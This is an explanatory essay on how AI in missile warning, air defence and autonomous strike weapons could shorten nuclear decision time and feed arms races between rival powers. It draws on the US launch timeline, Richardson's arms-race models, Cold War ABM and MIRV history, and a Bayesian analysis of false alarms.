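# How AI in early warning, air defence and autonomous strike can drive rival powers towards hair-trigger arsenals

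## From detection to decision: how little time there is

The United States, China and Russia are adding artificial intelligence to the systems that detect and stop attacks, and to the drones and missiles that carry them out. Many arms-control specialists worry that each addition prompts others. In a hypothetical rivalry between countries A and B, A's air-defence crews approve every shot by hand and fall behind in exercises, so A lets software fire the interceptors. Fewer of B's missiles would now get through, so B buys more, makes them faster and links them so that they can rearrange their attack in flight. A's defences then have to answer a larger volley in less time, so A removes another point at which a person could have said no. B now faces an opponent that reacts in seconds, so it worries about its own launchers and loosens its rules for firing them. Neither government meant to make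 war more likely, but on both sides the people who must judge whether an attack is real and how to respond now have less time. Analysts disagree about how closely real governments follow this pattern.

Mistakes cost most where the weapons are nuclear, and there the clock was short long before anyone added AI.

### The thirty-minute schedule

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs how the American system would handle a Russian missile attack. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, perform most of the early tasks.

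| Minutes after launch | What happens, according to Blair |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and sends the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence that North America faces a nuclear attack: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and the likely deaths in Russia |
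| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; crews confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
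| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

In the first few minutes, the crews have to distinguish a launch from the aurora, solar glare, known satellites and other background. They then work out whether the missile threatens anything the United States wants to protect, and notify the command centres. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) takes these steps from a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. According to the instruction, the rate of mistaken reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero.

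To confirm an attack, the American system looks for two independent detections that rest on different physics, one from a satellite that registers the heat of the rocket engine and one from a ground radar that registers an echo from the missile. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that this requirement is meant to reduce false positives and keep leaders confident in the warning. It also delays confirmation, because a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. In Blair's schedule, the radars contribute nothing until minute ten, but the president's briefing starts at minute nine. The first conversation about retaliation therefore rests on satellite data alone, which Hays thinks might be enough to wake the president.

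The briefing takes place in an emergency conference by telephone or video. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers would take part. They can advise, but the president has the authority to order a launch, and they must then pass the order on. Blair notes, however, that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

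Once the president has chosen, the procedure favours speed. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Two people must act together at critical steps, which guards against a rogue officer but not against a mistaken president. Nobody can call a missile back after it has left the silo. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Blair's figures, from more than forty years later, are of the same order.

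Of the half hour, Blair's schedule gives the president seven minutes at most, and part of that is spent hearing the radar results. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. The exact figure matters less than the schedule's lack of slack. In Blair's version, the last silo missile leaves in minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads may be arriving. If a warning crew needs three more minutes to rule out a faulty sensor, the president loses those three minutes. Carter administration officials objected to the arrangement for this reason, writing that a president might manage to decide within a few minutes but that policy should not require it.

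### Shorter flights

The half hour applies to intercontinental missiles. Hays puts the warning time for these at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on their launch point and path, and at "only minutes" for submarine-launched, hypersonic and regional weapons. By rough calculation, a ballistic missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away takes about twelve minutes on the path that needs the least energy, and less on a flatter one. A weapon travelling at five times the speed of sound, the lower limit of hypersonic speed, covers 1,000 kilometres in about eleven minutes.

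On Blair's schedule, a warhead with a twelve-minute flight would arrive while the radar crews are still confirming the attack, and five minutes before the president is due to choose. A government that wanted to fire before it landed would have to act on a single sensor's warning or decide in advance. Deciding in advance could mean pre-delegation, in which leaders give subordinates, or a machine, authority to fire under stated conditions. A submarine strike of this kind could be dangerous without hitting any silos, since it could be aimed at the capital while slower missiles are still on their way to other targets.

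Over intercontinental distances, a hypersonic glide vehicle saves the attacker little time, because the warheads of long-range ballistic missiles already re-enter the atmosphere at hypersonic speed. The newer glide vehicles and cruise missiles differ in being far more manoeuvrable at such speeds, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The defender therefore cannot predict a glider's target, and the glider can approach from an unexpected direction. China tested a glider in 2021 as part of a system that may be designed to put a warhead briefly into orbit and bring it down from an unusual direction. The United States, meanwhile, has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Flight times drop sharply only when hypersonic weapons are launched close to their targets, as those in Europe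 and the western Pacific would be.

The American military has already chosen speed over accuracy in warning of missiles with short flight times. The instruction that Hayes analysed sets a policy of "assured" warning for missile attacks on forces in a region. Crews send reports as fast as they can and accept that more of them will be false. An operator must take two separate actions to release a warning message in peacetime, but the site commander may cut that to one in a crisis. The policy makes sense for its main purpose, which is to get soldiers into shelter, because a false alarm does them little harm. Warning of a nuclear attack on the homeland follows a stricter standard that tolerates almost no error, but it uses the same satellites and some of the same ground stations.

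### Who keeps weapons ready to fire

A hair-trigger posture is an arrangement of forces and command rules that allows a state to fire its weapons within minutes of a warning. One option it gives the state is launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", but Hays uses that phrase only for a launch after the first enemy warheads have exploded.

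Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of the warheads on alert belonged to Russia and the United States. France and Britain kept smaller numbers ready, and China and India may have begun to do so occasionally. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had perhaps 34 deployed warheads and India a dozen, with considerable uncertainty about both figures.

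China is changing its practice more than any other state. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles. The Pentagon now believes that China is working towards what US officials call an "early warning counterstrike", which closely resembles launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, a detail that the Pentagon had not published before (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). That is close to the American pace in Blair's table. Beijing still affirms its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

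A state can keep warheads on high alert without planning to launch them on warning. At Congress's request, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied the problem at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. Their report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, describes a launch decision in response to a warning as "possible, but not prescribed". A president can always wait. Bombers can take off and submarines at sea are very hard to find, so almost all the pressure to decide within minutes comes from the missiles in silos. Even that pressure would be strong only if the enemy had launched a massive attack with a good chance of success, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues consider extremely unlikely. Successive administrations have kept the option to launch on warning but have planned so as not to depend on it.

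The warhead numbers support Chambers and colleagues, at least for the United States. Of the roughly 1,370 American warheads on ballistic missiles, Kristensen and Korda place 400 in silos and about 970 on submarines. A president who waited and lost every silo would still command a force that could destroy any attacker. Russia has more to lose by waiting, because about 890 of its roughly 1,600 missile warheads are on land, some of them on mobile launchers. Chambers and colleagues also concede that an American president who feared the command system itself would not survive might feel pressed to order a launch while it still worked, however many submarines were at sea.

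Their argument rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Where both sides have it and trust it, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, a condition strategists call crisis stability. Submarines are the usual way to secure this capability, because a boat hidden in mid-ocean protects its owner's ability to retaliate. But they can also undermine crisis stability, because a boat with accurate missiles close to an enemy's coast can strike faster than any land-based missile, and the enemy cannot easily tell which use its owner intends. Like the situation A and B faced at the start, this is a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less secure.

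### Three uses of AI, three degrees of human control

Discussion of "AI in nuclear command" tends to group together three uses that have little in common. The first is helping to detect an attack. Computers have done some of this since the 1970s, when American warning satellites began to recognise missile plumes automatically, and the US Missile Defense Agency has since experimented with AI that tells missile trajectories apart from clutter. The second is advising a person who keeps the formal decision, using software known as a decision aid. Hays imagines one that works like a war game in near real time and shows leaders how an adversary might answer each move. The third is choosing a target and striking it. A weapon that does this after activation, without further human action, is an autonomous weapon.

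These uses of AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Hays argues that clearer warning data would allow a longer conference with more people in it. But a decision aid could leave less time, for instance by proposing a pre-emptive strike before political leaders have had a chance to examine the reasoning. Because governments are secretive about current uses, Kristensen and Korda can only assume that AI in NC3 mainly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring forces from day to day. They also assume that it is largely absent from targeting, crisis advice and launch authority.

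Human control over a weapon also comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. American nuclear use is the clearest example. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, which covers the warning as well as the order. This promise does not determine how much judgement that person can exercise. In Blair's schedule, that depends on the few minutes available and on what the briefers choose to present.

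With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, can work this way. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and opens fire without waiting for approval. A sailor has only seconds to order it to hold fire.

Under full autonomy, nobody supervises the engagement after activation. The British Brimstone missile comes close to this in one of its modes. An aircraft's crew fires it towards an area where they expect enemy armour, and its radar seeker compares what it detects with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. The missile's software then picks a vehicle of the type the crew chose, and no one reviews the software's choice before impact.

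## Why one side's weapons prompt the other's: models and the Cold War test

In the rivalry between A and B, each government arms because the other does. Lewis Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of the two world wars, expressed this idea in a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write them as:

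dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the levels of armament of A and B, in weapons or in money, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. The term ky makes A build faster the more B has, and k sets the strength of this reaction. The term −ax slows A's build-up, because A has to pay for the weapons it already owns. The constant g is A's hostility towards B, which would make A arm even if B had nothing. In B's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

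Such a race settles if each round of building is smaller than the last. If A adds one weapon and keeps it, B builds l/b weapons before its own costs balance the new threat. A answers each of those with k/a of its own, so its first weapon leads it to want kl/ab more. If ab > kl, that number is less than one, and both arsenals level off. If ab < kl, each round is larger than the last, and two hostile countries go on arming without limit.

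If a = b = 1, g = h = 1 and k = l, the two countries are identical, so x = y. With k = l = 0.9, A stops building when 0.9x − x + 1 = 0, at x = 10. With k = l = 1.1, A's rate of building is 0.1x + 1, which never falls to zero. If both countries start with nothing and the coefficients are yearly rates, their arsenals grow as follows.

| Years | Arms on each side, k = l = 0.9 | Arms on each side, k = l = 1.1 |
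|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

After a year the two races differ by only about a tenth, so an analyst could hardly tell them apart that early. The outcome also depends on hostility. If g and h were −1, meaning that each country was well disposed towards the other, the pair with k = l = 1.1 would disarm completely if both started at the same level below 10, and race if both started at the same level above 10.

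AI could change several of these numbers. A rival's autonomous weapons may alarm a government more than the same number of crewed ones, which would raise k and l. Cheap drones and software may strain a budget less than ships and missiles, which would lower a and b. Either change would raise kl relative to ab, perhaps past it. If software only let both governments do everything twice as fast, every coefficient would double and ab and kl would both quadruple, leaving their ratio unchanged. The race would still level off at the same point, or still run away, but in half the time.

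Faria and Martynyuk prove that an arms race can also become unstable where ab > kl, and that it does so if governments react too late. In the example with k = l = 0.9, their formula gives a limit of about 0.83 years, or ten months. With a longer delay, any gap between the two arsenals swings back and forth by growing amounts. Faster procurement would therefore help to steady the race, but this result depends on the odd assumption that a government notices the burden of its own arsenal as late as it notices its rival's weapons. If only the reaction to the rival is late, a race with ab > kl settles however long the delay.

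The largest omission with regard to nuclear danger is how quickly each side would fire, since x and y measure only how much weaponry each has. A government could keep the same missiles for twenty years but switch from retaliating only after an attack has landed to launching on warning of one, and neither number would change.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) further objected that governments also arm to protect allies and respond to political events, that institutions slow and dampen their reactions, and that weapons compete for money with everything else. He cited a 1958 study in which the National Planning Association supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might drive the West to build half a million missiles. At the going price, those would have cost more than the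 American national product. Any real government would have given up long before that, which in Richardson's terms means that *a* rises with the cost.

### Jervis's two conditions

Richardson's equations treat all weapons alike. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the kind of weapon matters, and that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attack has the advantage, a state that waits may lose, so even a peaceful government has a reason to prepare to strike first. Such a government also cannot prove its intentions by buying only defensive weapons if other states cannot recognise them as defensive.

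Analysts disagree about whether AI gives the attacker an advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts fear AI could leave a rival unable to retaliate, either by locating its submarines and mobile launchers or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the AI were far more intelligent than people. The debate is mostly about systems that do not exist yet, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a government can become quick to fire in a crisis even if its beliefs about a first strike are wrong.

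The case for Jervis's other condition is stronger. A drone that patrols an airbase's fence can attack a rival's airbase if its operators load different instructions. A Phalanx gun looks the same from a passing ship whether or not a sailor has to approve its shots. Satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can count launchers, but neither can establish whether the software waits for human approval, and an update could change that the day after an inspection. A government can therefore hide that it has removed human approval, and has trouble proving that it hasn't.

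Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. In Richardson's equations, A would then be reacting to its guess about y. Hardware still sets some limits, since no software update can give a short-range interceptor enough fuel to reach a distant capital. The condition therefore applies best to weapons whose range and payload already allow both attack and defence.

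### Missile defence and multiple warheads

Missile defences can alarm a nuclear rival as much as offensive weapons do. An American defence too thin to stop a full Soviet attack might have stopped the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike, so Moscow could see it as part of a plan to attack. In June 1967, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to explain to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

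McNamara had already argued at home, in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react" to an American ABM system by enlarging its offensive force. The United States would have paid for the system and been no safer. He generalised this argument in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. According to the passages that the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon reproduces in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), McNamara held that an action by either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, necessarily triggers a reaction by the other. He said that "it is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race."

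In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system after all, ostensibly against China. Domestic politics was a large part of the reason. According to a summary by the State Department's Office of the Historian, McNamara warned President Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. Officials also expected that defending some cities would lead residents of the others to demand the same protection.

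George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on defence advisory panels, developed the idea in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, a 1969 article in Scientific American. He blamed uncertainty, and thought governments could not curb the race until they knew more about each other's intentions and capabilities. For example, new weapons take years to build, so an American planner who detects a few missile interceptors around Moscow has to decide immediately whether hundreds will follow. If the planner assumes they will, the United States builds weapons to counter them even if the Soviet Union never deploys them.

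The response in this case was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), a system that lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. An attacker therefore needs fewer missiles to saturate a defence, which means sending more warheads than it can engage in the time available. *The Origin of MIRV*, an undated case study by Leitenberg, puts the first American deployment on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. The Soviet Union followed on land in 1975 and on submarines in 1978.

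MIRVs were also well suited to counterforce, meaning attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons or their command system. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all 100 silos would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With three warheads per missile, it would take only 67, leaving the attacker with 33. Accuracy mattered too. Leitenberg cites calculations that a 50-kiloton warhead accurate to about an eighth of a mile had a 62% chance of destroying a silo of moderate strength, and that three such warheads raised the chance to 95%. So although strategists could justify MIRVs as a way to get through missile defences, they also gave both sides a stronger reason to fire first.

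The two governments wrote McNamara's reasoning into the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). Its preamble calls limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each country could have 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A companion agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, notes that the agreement did not limit warheads.

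So both sides went on adding warheads to the missiles they were allowed. Leitenberg puts the number of warheads on American submarines alone at more than 5,000. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side of the diplomacy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk (2016), does not believe him, and argues that everyone involved knew that warhead numbers would rise. The treaty therefore only partly supports the theory. It limited missile defences, but both countries kept the multiple-warhead missiles that were meant to overcome them. Nobody can know how many more missiles they would have built without the treaty.

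### Rival explanations

Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974) found that the United States usually underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. He was arguing mainly against the belief that exaggerated fear drives the spiral, in which American planners always overestimate Soviet plans, build to match the estimate, and so give Moscow a reason to build. He compared 51 long-range predictions from the defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union had deployed. He reported that the real number exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top in 42. On average, the Soviet Union added at least twice as many missiles as predicted. American spending on strategic forces, meanwhile, had been falling since its high plateau of 1956 to 1961.

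Many of the fifty-one cases were repeated forecasts of the same Soviet build-up, so there were fewer independent cases than the total suggests. A reply in The New York Review of Books argued that over twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the official worst case and that the government's experts had usually overestimated it. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Wohlstetter counted launchers and bombers, while Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, examined what Soviet missiles could do. He concluded that in the 1970s the United States had seriously overestimated their ability to destroy American missiles in their silos. These findings are compatible, since Washington could have underestimated the number of missiles while overestimating their quality.

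The Soviet Union may well have built more than Washington expected because it was reacting to the American lead. Richardson's equations require only that each side respond to what the other has, and in the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many strategic missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union, by Leitenberg's figures. Some of that lead was deliberate excess. In December 1962 McNamara privately advised President Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of the weapons required, "double it and buy it".

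Wohlstetter's stronger objection was that a threat can also discourage a response. McNamara rejected a large missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on defending the continent, partly because its experts had underestimated future Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs. If any response counts as a reaction, including building less or nothing, the theory can never be wrong, and Wohlstetter called it "a portentous tautology".

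Other critics look for domestic causes. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, set out to rebut the charge that American programmes start arms races. They rely heavily on interviews with former officials who had run or defended such programmes, but they also quote better evidence. The Pentagon's own history of the competition found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no simple cycle. A 1995 study for the Defense Department concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American technological advances, but that the size of its arsenal owed more to a defence industry that needed steady production. If that is right, the spiral explains the quality of weapons better than their quantity, and AI mostly offers improvements in quality.

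Even Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries influenced each other, but they reject the claim that American restraint would have brought Soviet restraint. They cite Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, to argue that the Soviets matched American build-ups but not American cuts: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

Rivalry between the armed services can enlarge an arsenal or limit it. In 1974 Congressman Les Aspin claimed that the Pentagon's real competition had always been between the Army and the Navy, not with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter replied that bureaucracies also compete to cut budgets and usually resist new ideas, so rivalry among them need not make an arsenal grow. As an example of such resistance, Leitenberg quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who said the Air Force repeatedly cancelled the air-launched cruise missile because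 it threatened the case for a new bomber.

### Do arms races lead to war?

An arms race can waste money without ending in war, and statistical studies differ on how often war follows. In 1979, Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of enemies. In 1983, Paul Diehl corrected for this and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that ten of the thirteen wars in his data had come without such a build-up.

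Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, since governments that expect a war arm for it. History also contains no full-scale war between two nuclear-armed great powers, so it offers little guidance about the case that matters most here.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958, in a passage the Federation of American Scientists later quoted, that war was more likely in short arms races than in long ones, and more likely when the sides competed in numbers than when they competed in quality. The distinction between numbers and quality is hard to apply to AI, which improves individual weapons and also makes it practical to use drones in very large numbers.

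It is also unclear how more weapons would cause a war, and Wohlstetter complained that neither Richardson nor his successors had explained it. He observed that the risk of an accidental nuclear war depends on whether commanders have protected communications and whether their missiles can survive long enough to let them wait for conclusive evidence of an attack. Both cost money, so a cheaper arsenal could be more dangerous. He noted that many of the proposals to launch on warning had come from people who wanted very small nuclear forces. The size of an arsenal is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to a hair-trigger posture.

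### Four tests of a reaction

To avoid Wohlstetter's tautology, an analyst needs evidence that could count against the claim that a weapons programme was a reaction to a rival. The analyst can usefully check the programme's timing, the reasons officials gave for it, whether its design fits the rival's system, and whether it would have existed anyway. The well-documented history of multiple warheads shows how each test works in practice.

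A reaction should come after the action, or at least after someone has good reason to expect it. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a partly declassified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the first American proposal for multiple warheads to 1957, three years before American intelligence confirmed Soviet work on missile defence in 1960. Engineers developed the specific MIRV concept after that confirmation, in 1962, and the government authorised it in 1965. The timing fits a reaction more clearly for decoys and other penetration aids, which help warheads get past a defence. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, Air Force work on them sped up in 1961, alongside new intelligence estimates of Soviet defences.

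The reasons officials gave in public for developing MIRV are hard to trust. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that MIRV was originally meant to cover more targets, because planners in 1961 and 1962 had counted more targets than missiles. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, testified in 1969 that work had begun before Washington knew of the defences around Moscow. But Laird was then asking Congress for an American ABM system, so he had reason not to admit that such systems provoke new offensive weapons. Even if his dates are right, MIRV could have been a reaction to the earlier Soviet tests. Ruchonnet, writing for readers with security clearances, gave both target coverage and Soviet defences as reasons and called them "entirely independent".

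A weapon's design is harder to misrepresent than the reasons people give for building it. Decoys are useless against an undefended target, so a missile that carries them was almost certainly built to counter a defence. High accuracy suggests a different purpose, because a warhead needs it to destroy a silo but not to get past interceptors or destroy a city. In November 1964 the Pentagon told the Navy to include both multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRV) and better guidance in its next submarine missile, with an ability to attack hardened targets as a goal. The need to penetrate Soviet defences cannot explain the better guidance. The multiple warheads fit either purpose, so their inclusion proves little.

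Whether a programme would have existed anyway is the most important test and the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. York, in *Origins of MIRV*, argued that so many separate projects were leading towards the weapon that stopping any one of them would have made little difference. One was a device for putting several satellites into different orbits. Leitenberg disagreed, pointing out that the Soviet Union had shown a similar skill in its early Venus probes without building MIRVs at the time. He concluded that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons". But the reason he considered decisive was the demand to cover more targets, which did not depend on Soviet missile defences. When the 1972 treaty all but removed those defences, the United States did not seriously consider giving up its MIRVs. Soviet defences probably affected how quickly the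 United States built the weapon and how officials argued for it, but they are unlikely to have been necessary for it.

This last test is even harder to apply to AI. Commercial firms would keep improving image recognition, navigation and planning software even if no government had a military rival, so the existence of a capable model is weak evidence that a government is reacting to one. Better evidence would be a government's decision to buy thousands of drones soon after its rival installed a new defence, or to let software fire without approval because the rival's missiles had become too fast for its own crews to respond.

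## How AI changes early warning and false alarms

Warning crews have minutes to judge whether a signal comes from an attacking missile, and the risk of a state firing nuclear weapons by mistake depends largely on their judgement. AI could make that judgement more accurate, or only quicker. Greater accuracy would usually make a mistaken launch less likely, but whether speed helps depends on how governments use the time saved.

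### How a signal becomes a warning

A warning satellite's infrared sensor picks up many bright points, most of them caused by sunlight, fires or burning gas. Software discards the faintest and tries to link the rest into tracks from one scan to the next. A point that stays still is probably a fire, while one that climbs and accelerates may be a rocket. Radar software links echoes in a similar way.

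The software then classifies each track by comparing its brightness, speed and direction with those of known missiles, and estimates where the object will land. When the data pass preset thresholds, for instance because an object is on a ballistic path, the system raises an alert automatically, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Staff at the command centres compare the alert with data from other sensors, because American rules call for two independent detections. This comparison may become harder, because crews will have to decide how much to trust data from uncertified satellites. The main warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but Hays points out that newer networks of smaller satellites may contribute data without it.

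The crews rate their confidence and pass the warning up through a series of conference calls. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reconstructs this process from public sources. A sign of attack from one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate it. If another kind of sensor corroborates it, officers convene a Threat Assessment Conference. Only a high-confidence rating leads to a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983 the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year, but no more than two threat assessment conferences in any year. Barrett and colleagues know of no American attack conference. Crews were therefore catching nearly every false alarm at the lowest level, and AI would have to improve on that record.

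### Where machine learning comes in

Much of the software in this process follows rules that engineers wrote. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile-warning systems use such rules to identify a launch and its path, and operators then check the result. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can trace an error to its cause. Machine-learning software instead derives its rules from examples. It can pick up patterns that nobody has described, but its errors are harder to explain.

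The clearest example of newer AI in use is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. NORAD used to keep these data in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that combining them has helped operators assess threats faster.

Other uses are at an earlier stage. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi also describes proposals for software that would compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

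In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for AI that would turn radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into alerts about space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the office wanted each alert to carry a confidence score and to appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. Depending on how the military set it up, an alert could go to an analyst, to a supervisor or straight into an automated command system. The invitation is evidence that the Pentagon wants such a system, not that one would work, and it covers missile threats in general, not only nuclear ones.

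Strategic Command wants to use AI in NC3 to process data, share information with allies and support decisions. Saltini and colleagues infer from its statements and other official documents that warning and decision support will come first, with updating target lists during a crisis as a secondary use. Hays suggests that AI could also reroute messages when an enemy jams or cuts the usual links. None of these uses would let software order a launch, and Hays says the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

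Analysts disagree about how far the integration of AI has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the national nuclear laboratories. This is weak evidence about early warning, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning system. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led some of the Pentagon's early work on AI, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. He did expect it in nearby intelligence and surveillance systems that influence nuclear decisions. Some of this disagreement is about whether older, rule-based software counts as AI. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations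 were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued.

### How much should anyone believe an alarm?

Whatever software a crew uses, the meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

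P(attack | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an attack, as judged before any alarm, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack. All three refer to the same period, say an hour. The numbers below are illustrative because the real ones are secret or unknown.

Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours without an attack. In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about a million false alarms. An alarm would therefore have about a 0.1% chance of being real. If AI cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, there would still be about 10,000 false alarms, or ten for every real one, and the chance that an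 alarm was real would rise to about 9%.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real if f is 1 in 1,000 | Chance the alarm is real if f is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.9% |

The bottom row could represent a severe crisis. The sensors are no better than before at telling a missile from sunlight, but an alarm is now far more likely to be real because an attack was more likely to begin with. An officer who assumes that every alarm is false will almost always be right in peacetime, but in a crisis that assumption could leave a country unprepared for a real attack. Dropping it would also be dangerous, because one in eleven of the poorer system's alarms would still be false.

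Nobody can measure p, and frightened leaders may put it too high. Suppose they believe it is 1% when it is really one in 10,000. After an alarm from the poorer system, they would be 91% sure of an attack, when the true probability was 9%. After an alarm from the better one, they would be 99.9% sure, and the true probability would be 91%. Fear therefore distorts the leaders' estimate less when the sensors are more accurate. An hour without an alarm would also lower a prior chance of 1% to about one in 10,000 for that hour, with either system.

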